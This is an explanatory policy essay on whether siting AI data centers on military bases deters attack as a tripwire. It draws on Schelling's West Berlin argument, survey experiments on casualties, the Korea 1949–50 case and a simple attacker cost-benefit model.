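# AI data centers on military sites as a tripwire against attack

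## The argument for placing AI data centers on military sites, and the argument against it

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Compute is the field's term for these chips and the buildings, power and cooling they need. Private companies own most of the world's compute and have usually built it on commercial land. But in October 2025 the US Air Force invited developers to put AI data centers on more than 3,000 acres at five of its bases, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers on its bases*.

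Co-location means placing a data center on a military site or directly beside one. The argument for it is that it would deter an attack, because a strike on the data center would also be a strike on the state itself, much as killing soldiers posted on a frontier would be. The argument against it is that it gives civilian computing a military character, making the data center a lawful and more valuable target. Both arguments draw on older ideas about war, and no conflict has yet tested either of them on a data center inside a base.

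### Why a state might attack an AI data center

Most data centers look like warehouses from the outside. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, describes long rows of server racks inside, with cooling equipment, batteries and backup generators. A rack of ordinary processors draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100. A conventional center might need 20 megawatts, enough for 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. A single training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, may soon need up to a gigawatt, fifty times as much. Developers are planning even larger campuses, including an 11-gigawatt one in Texas.

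AI data centers make good targets. They cannot move, they cost billions, and they depend on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can hit instead of the building. The damage also spreads to every customer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) reports that an accidental fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia in October 2025 set off more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banking, logistics and government work. The most advanced compute is also concentrated in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie put the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute in 2026 at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of GDP.

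Some attackers want only leverage. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and the two Modern War Institute authors think it did so to punish American companies and the regional organisations that store data on their servers, and to threaten further attacks.

A different motive comes from the race to build more capable AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that great powers will disable a rival's AI project if it seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. (Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) They argue that if a state builds such a system and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly,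 a lead so large that even its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. Rivals lose by waiting in both cases, so they have reason to act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. As a precedent for such thinking, they cite the early 1960s, when Washington seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme but did not go through with it.

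Hendrycks and colleagues foresee attacks that escalate in steps, starting with espionage to identify targets. Covert sabotage comes next. A bribed or blackmailed insider might tamper with training data or a model's weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model), or hackers might quietly make chips fail more often. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim may never learn why its model came out poor. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then physical strikes on the data center or its power supply, and finally a wider conflict in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. Strategists often call the lower steps "below-threshold" attacks, because the victim may hesitate to treat them as acts of war. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, given how much the lower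 steps can do. They also think a defender could not stop such strikes, since nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction.

The premise most open to doubt is that winning the AI race brings domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first state to build AI that matches the best humans in every field would gain the power to subdue all the others. If it would not, the other states could resist together and perhaps catch up, and stopping the leader would justify far less risk. This objection only partly weakens the theory, because governments act on what they believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves list preventive war among the dangers of a race, because a state that believes the winner will dominate has an incentive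 to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore be right about how a frightened government would act even if they are wrong about what advanced AI can do.

### The tripwire argument

Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that an attack would not be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example through air defences or thick concrete. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target exposed and threatens severe retaliation.

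A threat to retaliate has to be credible, but retaliation is dangerous for the defender, so an attacker may guess that the defender will not follow through. The doubt is greatest in extended deterrence, where a state threatens to respond to an attack on someone else, such as an ally. Scholars of deterrence describe two ways for a government to make such a threat more believable. It can tie its hands by ensuring that backing down later would badly harm it, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money on the commitment that it will not recover whatever happens later.

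A tripwire is a small force or asset, too weak to stop an attack, that a state puts in the attacker's path so that an attack will draw the state into the fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) traces the idea's fame to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied it in 1966 to the American garrison in West Berlin. A tripwire works, if it works at all, mainly by tying hands, since the government that posted the soldiers would find it hard to ignore their deaths. The billions spent on a data center add very little as a sunk-cost signal to a rival, because a company that builds for profit would spend that money whether or not its government meant to fight.

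Applied to compute, the argument runs in four steps.

1. The site belongs to the state. An attacker who hits it cannot describe the strike as a blow against a private company.
2. Soldiers and other government personnel live and work there, and a strike puts their lives at risk.
3. If they died, the government could not let the matter pass. Voters would punish it for doing nothing, and other states would doubt its promises.
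4. The attacker foresees all this, expects retaliation, and leaves the site alone.

How much the first step adds depends on the country. A missile strike on a private data center in Virginia is already an attack on American soil. Vogt and Kollars expect borders alone to protect most data centers in the United States and China from all but the most aggressive attacks, so moving them onto bases would add a little to a threat of retaliation that is already fairly believable. A base would add more in an allied country, where Washington could treat the loss of a company's building as mainly the host's problem but would struggle to treat an attack on an American base that way.

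The second step fits data centers badly. An invader can hardly get past a frontier garrison without killing some of its soldiers, but a data center consists mostly of machines. An attacker could strike at night, give a warning, or cut the power line several miles outside the fence, and kill nobody. Argentina took similar care in 1982, when it ordered its landing force in the Falklands to overcome the small British garrison without killing anyone. Britain still went to war, which suggests that seizing territory can provoke a government even if nobody dies, though disabling a data center is a smaller injury than occupying an island.

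Reiter and Poast reject the third step even for soldiers. They argue that governments can and do absorb the deaths of small forces. They add that an attacker that expects anger may still go ahead in the hope of a fait accompli, an attack that ends before the defender can respond and leaves the defender to choose between acceptance and a wider war. A strike on a data center is close to a fait accompli by nature. A defender can send reinforcements to try to retake an overrun garrison, but after a data center is destroyed it can only rebuild and punish the attacker, so the tripwire here rests on punishment alone.

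No official or scholar seems to have expressly argued for using AI data centers as a tripwire, so the argument has to be assembled from proposals made for other purposes. The closest is in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which calls for the US government to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. Such a declaration would commit Washington to respond wherever the assets were. Several Gulf governments have hoped for something similar from hosting American AI companies, a bet that Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* described as untested. In War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), Kody McKinley, a US Army veteran, titled a section "Data Centers Are the New Military Bases", but he meant that they give Washington influence over its partners, and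 he counted them as targets too. The Air Force did not offer deterrence as a reason for opening its bases to data centers, and the official in charge of its installations spoke instead of keeping America "at the forefront of innovation".

### The counter-argument

Opponents of co-location can accept that the tripwire argument has some force and still think co-location does more harm than good. Their reasoning also has four steps.

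1. Military use, or a military location, can take away a data center's legal protection as a civilian object.
2. The site becomes worth more to an attacker, because disabling it now hurts the armed forces as well as a company.
3. The strike becomes cheaper in political terms, because the attacker can present it as an ordinary act of war.
4. The attacker therefore gains more from a strike than before and pays less for it.

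The legal step depends on the concept of a military objective, an object that armed forces may lawfully attack because it contributes effectively to military action and its loss gives a definite military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) notes that the law has no category for "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and soldiers; an object is either civilian or a military objective. Its location, nature, purpose or use can decide which it is, and *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament institute (UNIDIR), applies that test to data centers that serve both civilian and military customers. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept (2026) that a center used solely or mainly for military work is targetable, and that this includes centers supporting the Pentagon's shared cloud contract.

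There is already some evidence of how an attacker would justify such an attack politically. The digital-rights group SMEX reports that, ten days after the strikes on Amazon's sites, Iran's Tasnim news agency warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. SMEX holds that data centers should not be lawful targets, and wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep them from becoming so. It worries about entanglement, in which civilian and military functions share a site or system, so that an attack on one is an attack on the other. The tripwire argument depends on entanglement because it requires an attacker to see the data center and the state as a single thing, which also gives the attacker a reason to strike.

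Secrecy may further raise the value of the target. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to attack every data center, and they want rivals to be able to tell a project that aims at a dangerous lead from one that runs consumer services. A fence and armed guards make the two harder to distinguish from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government-run compound in the American desert, built to reach superintelligence first, to alarm China and invite an attack. A commercial building on leased base land is much less provocative, but a rival's intelligence service might have trouble telling it apart from such a compound.

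The strength of the counter-argument depends on what the data center did before the move and who might attack it. If it already ran military work from a business park, it may have lost its legal protection there, and a rival that knew about the work already valued it as a military target. Such a center would lose little by moving onto a base, while one that served only banks and hospitals would lose far more. Legal protection also does little to deter a government that ignores the law of war, so co-location gives up little protection against that kind of attacker.

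### A simple model

The two arguments disagree about quantities, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let s be the chance that a strike succeeds, V the value to the attacker of disabling the site, c the attacker's own costs, including political and legal ones, p the chance that the defender retaliates, and R the cost of that retaliation to the attacker. An attacker that weighs these things coolly strikes if

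s×V > c + p×R

The left side is what the attacker expects to gain, and the right side is what it expects to lose. These are the attacker's estimates, so p is low if the attacker thinks the defender is timid, even if the defender would certainly retaliate. The tripwire argument is that co-location raises p, and the counter-argument is that it raises V and lowers c. The numbers below are invented, and only the direction of the changes is meaningful.

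| Case (invented numbers) | s | V | c | p | R | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center on civilian land | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 70 | +10, strike pays |
| Co-location raises only p | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 90 | −10, strike deterred |
| Co-location also raises V and lowers c | 0.8 | 120 | 10 | 0.7 | 100 | 96 | 80 | +16, strike pays |

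In the second row the tripwire deters the strike, because raising the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.7 turns the attacker's net gain into a net loss. In the third row the chance of retaliation is also 0.7, but the attacker gains more than it would by striking a data center on civilian land. Either side effect alone would undo the deterrent. With V at 120 and c at 20 the attacker gains 6, and with V at 100 and c at 10 it breaks even.

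With the same figures, any p above 0.6 would deter a strike on a data center on civilian land, but after co-location raises V and lowers c, p has to exceed 0.86. For the tripwire to work, an attacker would have to think retaliation very likely, which is hard to achieve at a site where a strike might kill nobody.

The result differs for a center that already did military work in its business park. It has the higher V and lower c from the outset, so with p at 0.5 the attacker gains 36 from a strike. Moving the center onto a base raises p to 0.7 and cuts the gain to 16. That is not enough to deter the strike, but a somewhat larger rise in p would be. In this model, the case for co-location therefore depends on how much of the center's military character existed before the move.

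Denial lowers s, the strike's chance of success. In the first row, a strike is no longer worthwhile once s falls below 0.7, even if the threat of retaliation stays the same. A base with air defences to spare could help, although they would do nothing against the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Their theory also implies a very large V. With s, c and R as in the first row, a strike is worthwhile whenever V is above 150, even if retaliation is certain (p = 1). A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival might value the target well above that. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the value of winning, and the attacker agrees with them, V falls and a modest tripwire may be enough.

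Real attackers have a full range of options, but the model includes only a missile strike or no attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker considers covert sabotage. It succeeds half the time (s = 0.5), delays the project without destroying it (V = 40), and costs little (c = 2). The victim will probably never be sure enough of the culprit to retaliate (p = 0.1, with R still 100). The expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is 12, for a net gain of 8. If co-location works exactly as its supporters hope, the attacker's net payoff from a missile strike falls from +10 to −10. The payoff from sabotage remains +8, because sabotage kills nobody and doesn't trigger the tripwire, so the attacker switches to sabotage.

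Guards and background checks might reduce the chance of sabotage by someone who has to get inside. But Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that letting large numbers of outsiders onto a base leaves a lot of room for espionage and sabotage. Hackers can also attack over the network without entering the base.

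## The West Berlin garrison, and whether soldiers' deaths force a government to act

The tripwire idea is famous mostly because of West Berlin. After the Second World War, American, British and French troops occupied this part of the city, which was surrounded by communist East Germany and about 100 miles from the West German border. This garrison could not have held West Berlin for long against the Soviet army, but the Soviets never attacked. Thomas Schelling argued that the garrison deterred them because the soldiers' deaths would have forced their governments to fight. Later claims that something too weak to defend itself can still deter an attacker are modeled on his argument. It applies to data centers only if the garrison did deter an attack and soldiers' deaths do push governments into fighting.

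### Schelling's argument

In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against an ally with general nuclear war. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, explains in the *Introduction* (2025) to a book on commitments to allies why this threat was hard to believe. Carrying it out would invite Soviet nuclear retaliation, so Washington would have to choose between suicide and surrender, and Moscow could reasonably guess that it would give up an ally's territory. Treaties did not remove the doubt. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide what response is appropriate, and France had shown in 1938, when it abandoned Czechoslovakia, that a government could find excuses not to honor an alliance.

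Schelling took his solution from the economics of bargaining. A buyer who can prove that he is unable to pay more is in a stronger position than one who merely says so. In the same way, Schelling thought, a government could make a threat believable by leaving itself as little choice as possible about carrying it out. The ancient Greeks sometimes made their promises believable by exchanging hostages, whom the other side would kill if a city broke its word. A garrison on an ally's soil works like a hostage whom the enemy cannot avoid harming if it attacks.

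In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do in West Berlin. "Bluntly, they can die", he answered, and "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". His argument relied on particular features of the city. An invader could not take it without fighting the soldiers there, it was too small for the West to ignore a minor encroachment as it might on a long frontier, and Schelling saw no graceful way for the troops to give ground. He concluded that West Berlin was one of the most impregnable outposts of modern times.

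Schelling grouped pride, honour and reputation together, but soldiers' deaths can push a government to act through two different mechanisms, reputation and revenge. A government that ignored the deaths would show its enemies that they could overrun its allies, and even its own troops, at little risk. An angry public may also demand that someone be punished. Wrecking a data center without killing anyone could still damage a government's reputation, but it would be less likely to provoke a demand for revenge, because people usually want revenge for deaths.

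### What Moscow and Washington intended

When Schelling wrote, nobody in the West could check what Soviet leaders had planned. Scholars have since read many of the records, and Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, conclude from them that Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin, even in the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61. East German and Soviet leaders privately discussed propping up the East German economy, stemming the flow of refugees, winning Western recognition for East Germany and perhaps closing the routes into the city, but they did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. In June 1959 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, said privately that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall. In the summer of 1961, as the communist governments prepared to seal the border between East and West Berlin, their military discussions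 were about whether they could deter NATO.

The archives cannot show whether the garrison deterred a Soviet attack, because they would look much the same if Moscow had never wanted the city badly enough to take it by force. If no one planned an attack, there may have been none for the garrison to stop. A defender of Schelling can answer that leaders do not plan things they already know to be mad, and that Khrushchev sounds like a man who feared what the West might do. Even if fear did restrain Moscow, the United States also had a nuclear arsenal and a far larger army in West Germany, so it is hard to show that the few thousand soldiers in Berlin added much to that fear.

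The Soviet side put pressure on West Berlin without shooting at the garrison. In 1948 Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals, and the Western powers had to supply the city by air for almost a year. In 1961 the East Germans built the Wall. A rival could put similar pressure on a data center by cutting its supply lines outside the military site.

Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) questions whether Washington meant the garrison as a tripwire. Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands because doing so can draw them into the wrong war. On his account, Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe as tripwires. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, when American officials recognised that soldiers' deaths might drag them into a war over the city, they took steps to make such deaths less likely. Officials relying on a tripwire would have had reason to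 leave the soldiers exposed.

James Fearon, who set out the distinction between tied hands and sunk costs in 1997, reasoned that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands, even though doing so raises the risk of war. Reiter thinks they are more likely to sink costs, which makes a threat more believable while leaving them free to stay out. If Reiter is right, governments are less likely to choose a commitment like co-location, which works mainly by tying their hands.

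Reiter's evidence also partly supports Schelling. American officials tried to keep soldiers out of harm's way because they thought deaths might force them to act. Reiter thinks governments avoid some methods of tying their own hands because those methods might work, although he adds that states often doubt that the deaths of a small force would set off a demand for revenge.

### Survey evidence on deaths and support for war

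Two political scientists, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, have used survey experiments to test the link from deaths to war, which Schelling did not test. They described an early experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them five pairs of imaginary conflicts in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 characteristics of each conflict, including whether American troops were stationed in the victim's country and how many casualties the United States could expect. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, chance alone decides which characteristics appear together, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

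| Characteristic of the conflict | Compared with | Change in support for US intervention (percentage points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim's country | No troops | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
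| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The presence of troops had a very small effect on people's views. A treaty or a vote at the United Nations mattered more, and the prospect of failure or heavy losses had about five times the effect of the troops. The size of the force made almost no difference, which slightly supports Schelling's view that a few thousand soldiers could serve the same political purpose as a much larger army.

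But no American died in these stories. The troops were in the country and could easily have become involved, and Ward and Musgrave said that a direct attack on them might produce a stronger reaction. They tested this in a 2021 preprint, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, with two experiments about attacks on troops stationed abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a demand for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), published in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, they combined a conjoint experiment with vignettes, short stories that differ in a detail or two between groups of respondents. They judged the effect to be "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

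Michael Tomz, another political scientist, asked a different question and got a result that fits Schelling's argument better. His respondents read about a country that attacked its neighbour and an American president who threatened to push the invaders out but did not. They disapproved of the president more if the story said that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain. In their story, a terrorist group had captured British soldiers, and the prime minister threatened to act but did nothing. Disapproval was higher when the story included the deaths of four British combat pilots.

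Both sets of results can be true. Musgrave and Ward measured how many people want to fight, while Tomz measured how harshly people judge a president who breaks his word. A voter might oppose a war and still think badly of a president who threatened one and backed down. Tomz's respondents had read an explicit threat, so his result applies most to a tripwire backed by a public promise. Washington could make such a promise about data centers wherever they were built, and the declaration that the Center for Strategic and International Studies has called for would be one.

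All these experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and people may answer differently when a war is real. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, 50 percent of Americans in July 2021 supported sending US troops to Ukraine if Russia invaded the rest of the country. By mid-2022, after Russia had invaded, 38 percent supported sending them. The drop suggests that surveys can overstate support for fighting, though Russia had not attacked American forces, and nobody knows how support would have changed if it had.

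Leaders also influence how the public reacts. Rachel Stein found that even a very vengeful public does not demand war over a slight provocation when its leader is reluctant. With the right speech, though, a leader can turn the desire for revenge into support for war. Some surveys have also found that a president can avoid much of the public penalty for backing away from a threat by speaking to the public. Deaths may therefore make it easier for a government to fight if it wants to, without making it hard to refuse. An attacker would then learn little from the number of soldiers at the site and would have to judge what the leader wants.

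### When Americans did die

German submarines attacked two American destroyers, the *Kearny* and the *Reuben James*, in October 1941, killing 126 men before the United States had entered the Second World War. There was no public outrage, President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent, which suggests that potential recruits thought more about the danger than about revenge. Yet Roosevelt had been willing to confront Germany. In September, after a submarine fired on the destroyer *Greer* and hit nobody, he announced that the navy would attack German warships in waters under its protection. A defender of tripwires could say that by October he had little left to order short of full-scale war. But a tripwire is supposed to bring a state fully into a war, and these deaths did not bring the United States in.

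In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, members of a peacekeeping force in Lebanon's civil war. Ten years later 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. Neither loss led the public to demand a larger war, and in both cases the government eventually brought its forces home without a public backlash.

Defenders can fairly reply that neither force was a tripwire. The troops were peacekeepers, no foreign army was conquering an ally, and few Americans thought that much depended on who governed Beirut or Mogadishu. West Berlin, by contrast, stood for the whole American position in Europe. But defenders who argue this concede that a government responds to deaths when it already cares about the place, so its response depends on the value of what was attacked. A data center's value depends on how badly the government needs the compute, which is the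 same whether the building stands on a base or in a business park.

Soldiers' deaths can also make the public want to withdraw. A study by Thiemo Fetzer and colleagues, summarised in National Affairs' *On guard*, used the timing of survey interviews in nine countries that had troops in Afghanistan to isolate the effect of losing soldiers. Deaths increased news coverage of the war and public demand for withdrawal, and a survey experiment gave the same result. But Afghanistan was a long war, and people who lose patience with a long war might still be furious at a surprise attack.

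The January 2024 attack in Jordan fits the tripwire theory better. Iran-backed militias launched at least 166 attacks on American troops in Iraq, Syria and Jordan in the months after October 7, 2023, according to Defense Priorities' *Do Americans want U.S. troops in the Middle East?* (2024). (Defense Priorities is a think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy.) On January 28 a drone killed three soldiers in Jordan. President Biden vowed to retaliate, and his administration prepared strikes over several days, according to Defense Priorities' *The U.S. public has never been more anti-war. Biden isn't taking note* (2024). American aircraft then hit militia sites in Iraq and Syria, though not Iran itself, on a much larger scale than after the earlier attacks, which had killed no soldiers.

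Even so, the American troops had not deterred the militias from attacking. In a poll taken before the three soldiers died, most respondents did not know that American troops were in Syria or under attack there, and they indicated that deaths would increase their opposition to the US presence. The public could hardly have forced Biden to retaliate over a deployment that most people had not heard of. Biden chose to respond, and he kept the response limited. The prospect of a similar response would give a data center some protection, since an attacker might hold back if it expected even a few days of bombing. But Schelling claimed much more for Berlin, where the soldiers' deaths were supposed to bring in the whole of American power.

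A government that would respond to an attack with great force can still fail to deter it. Poast and Reiter point to Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990, which all attacked expecting the American or British public to want peace once it faced the prospect of a bloody war, and were all wrong. Their mistake is easy to repeat, because democracies have a reputation for disliking casualties. Poast and Reiter quote a leading Chinese admiral who said in 2018 that casualties were what the United States feared most.

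The Atlantic Council, however, reports that Beijing is increasingly exploring military options that avoid striking American forces, so as to deny Washington a galvanising event such as Pearl Harbor. A government that plans this way believes that deaths would matter, which is the best evidence here that a tripwire can influence a capable rival. That influence might be limited, though, because the rival can pursue the same goal by other methods, and a data center leaves it more room to do that than a garrison would.

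### Lost lives and lost hardware

A strike on a data center might kill nobody, so the tripwire argument for data centers has to rely on the loss of property to force a government to act, as soldiers' deaths are supposed to.

The closest evidence comes from a survey reproduced by Vandenbroeck. It described an attack on an American aircraft carrier off the coast of a US treaty ally. Half the respondents read that 250 sailors had died, and the other half read that nobody had. A counterstrike on Chinese ships and aircraft was supported by 57 percent of those who read about deaths and 51 percent of those who didn't. Among Republicans, the figures were 67 and 60 percent. The margin of error was three points, so the effect of the deaths could be quite a bit smaller or larger than six points.

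This result seems encouraging for co-location. Most of the people who would retaliate for the deaths of 250 sailors would also retaliate for a damaged ship, so an attack on state property can provoke a public even if nobody dies. But a carrier is a warship with thousands of people aboard, and almost everybody recognises it as a symbol of American power. A cloud company's server hall is a much less obvious symbol, even with a sentry at the gate. None of these experiments varied whether a destroyed building belonged to the armed forces or to a company, or whether it stood on a base, so they don't test co-location directly.

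Governments have also treated the absence of deaths as a reason to hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off a strike on Iran at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. That December a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, and Trump ordered air strikes on the militia he blamed. Within a week, after a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. Trump used force against the same adversary after the contractor's death but not after the loss of the drone. The death was not the only difference between the two decisions, however, because tension had risen in the meantime.

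Whether the destruction of a data center could force a government to act depends partly on which of the two mechanisms matters more. If it is mainly revenge, as Musgrave and Ward's preprint suggests, an attack on an empty building gives the public little to avenge. If it is reputation, a building might be enough, provided that other governments see it as the state's own and expect the state to respond to an attack on it. Putting the data center on a military base makes that more likely.

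Schelling's condition that there be no graceful way out is harder for a data center to meet. A government cannot replace soldiers who have died, but if it loses chips it can order more, help the company rebuild, demand compensation, impose sanctions, and tell voters that nobody was hurt. Rebuilding could take years, and the delay might harm the country enough to give it a strong reason to retaliate. But that reason comes from the value of the compute, and it would be just as strong if the data center had stood on commercial land.

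The earlier model's invented attacker loses 100 if the victim retaliates and comes out 10 ahead on average when the chance of retaliation is 50 percent. As a crude assumption, each extra point of public support for retaliation adds a point to that chance. The six points that 250 deaths added in the carrier survey would then raise it to 56 percent, and the attacker would still come out 4 ahead. Deterring it would take an increase of more than ten points, and a strike on a nearly empty building would not produce even six.

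A government could try to make a data center a stronger tripwire by stationing people there, such as a unit of soldiers. It would then face the choice that American officials faced over Berlin. If it had warning of a strike, it could leave the soldiers in place and risk a war over a building, or it could move them out. Withdrawing the garrison from West Berlin would have meant abandoning the city and its people, but evacuating a data center for a few nights would look like ordinary prudence. An attacker could therefore expect an evacuation, or even prompt one by giving a warning.

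## Korea in 1949 and 1950: a large force and a token one

The Soviet side never planned an attack on West Berlin, so nobody can show that the garrison there stopped one. North Korea did plan an attack on South Korea, and Soviet records show that Stalin, who had to approve it, asked how many American troops were stationed there. He refused in 1949, when there were thousands, and agreed in 1950, after most of them had left. Reiter and Poast take the two decisions as evidence that stationed troops deter an attack if they can change the course of the fighting, and that a token force deters very little.

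### Stalin's two decisions

After the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union divided Korea, which had been a Japanese colony. Kim Il Sung led the communist North and Syngman Rhee the non-communist South, and both wanted to unify the country by force. Kim needed Soviet help to try, and in March 1949 he asked Stalin for it. Stalin did not object in principle, but he first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said up to 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because he expected the Americans to "interfere in case of hostilities".

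The United States then withdrew most of these troops. In September Moscow asked the North Koreans how many were left and how much help they could give in a war. The North Koreans answered that between 500 and 2,400 remained, and that American instructors would immediately help to organise the fighting. If the South Korean army had stayed the same size, the American share of the defending force would have fallen from a quarter to between 1 and 4 percent. American officials privately recognised that they were leaving a "trip-wire".

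In January 1950 Kim promised Stalin that he could take Seoul, the southern capital, within days. Stalin approved the invasion in April. He told Kim that the war had to be quick, so that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". Kim assured him that southerners would rise against Rhee and rally to a new government before Washington could act. The invasion began on June 25. When Stalin heard that the North Koreans had shot down American bombers, he sent word to Kim that the sooner Kim finished the war, the smaller the chance of American intervention.

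Other things besides troop numbers changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Chinese communists won their civil war that autumn. Stalin also came to think that a Korean war would help keep China from challenging him for the leadership of the communist world. Reiter and Poast claim that he wanted a rapid victory and knew that American numbers affected his chances of getting one. They do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion, or that Stalin would have refused again without it.

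The 1949 decision also fits Schelling's theory better than Reiter and Poast suggest. Twenty thousand Americans were more than all the Western troops in West Berlin, and Washington would have found it hard to ignore their deaths. Stalin may have feared those soldiers or the army that would have followed them. A large force strengthens the defence and makes it harder for its government to back down, so we cannot tell which effect made him refuse. The 1950 decision is more informative, because the Americans who remained had almost no fighting power and Stalin went ahead.

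### Did Stalin doubt American resolve?

A rival explanation blames a speech by Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state. In January 1950 he described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Ryukyus, which seemed to leave South Korea out. On this account, Stalin attacked because he thought Washington would not fight. The difference matters because a tripwire is meant to remove doubt about whether a country will fight. A more convincing commitment might have stopped Stalin if he doubted American will, but perhaps not if he thought the Americans would fight and arrive too late.

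Reiter and Poast answer that Acheson's speech was less of an invitation than its reputation suggests. Acheson also said that the United Nations would resist aggression in the Pacific, and press coverage implied that South Korea was inside the perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately doubted that he was giving the country up, and at one point described the speech as a "smokescreen". Stalin still worried about American intervention months later, and he would have had little reason to insist on secrecy and haste if he had thought Washington indifferent.

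This is a good answer to the claim that the speech caused the war, but it does not completely separate American willingness to fight from timing. Stalin told Kim that speed would lower the chance of intervention. He seems to have thought that the Americans might fight, but would be less willing to if the war was already lost.

He was wrong. Truman ordered American aircraft and ships into action two days after the invasion, and ground troops within the week. The North Koreans took Seoul in three days and by August held all but the south-eastern corner of the country, but American reinforcements helped to drive them back, and the war ended in 1953 with the border roughly where it had been. The United States was willing to fight for South Korea, but that had not prevented the war. The instructors had little to do with Truman's decision either. He saw the invasion as a test of whether the West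 would resist communist expansion, and probably would have even if there had been no Americans in the country.

Germany's plans before the First World War, another of Reiter and Poast's cases, show the same thing more clearly. The German army meant to defeat France quickly by marching through neutral Belgium. Its commanders assumed that Britain would enter the war, which is what a tripwire is supposed to make an attacker believe. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, expected to meet British troops in Belgium eventually, but he went ahead because he thought they would come too late to save Belgium or France. Reiter and Poast conclude that a few British soldiers posted in Belgium beforehand would have changed nothing, while a force large enough to delay the Germans might have deterred them. Britain posted nobody, so this is a guess, but the expectation that Britain would fight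 did not deter the German commanders.

### Wider evidence on stationed troops

Statistical studies cover many more cases, although they measure something looser than a tripwire. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, combined data on American forces abroad since 1955 with records of militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to war. It separated heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, from light ground forces and from air and naval forces. It also separated troops inside an ally's borders from troops in nearby countries. Heavy ground forces stationed near an ally had one of the clearest links with less conflict, while air and naval forces had little or no such link.

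Light ground forces stationed inside the ally are the closest thing in these data to a tripwire, and they were associated with more disputes but not more wars. Frederick and colleagues suggest that such troops may provoke an adversary without being strong enough to deter it. They warn that the result depends heavily on one country, Japan, and that their statistics cannot establish cause. The Army also had an interest in a finding that ground forces deter best.

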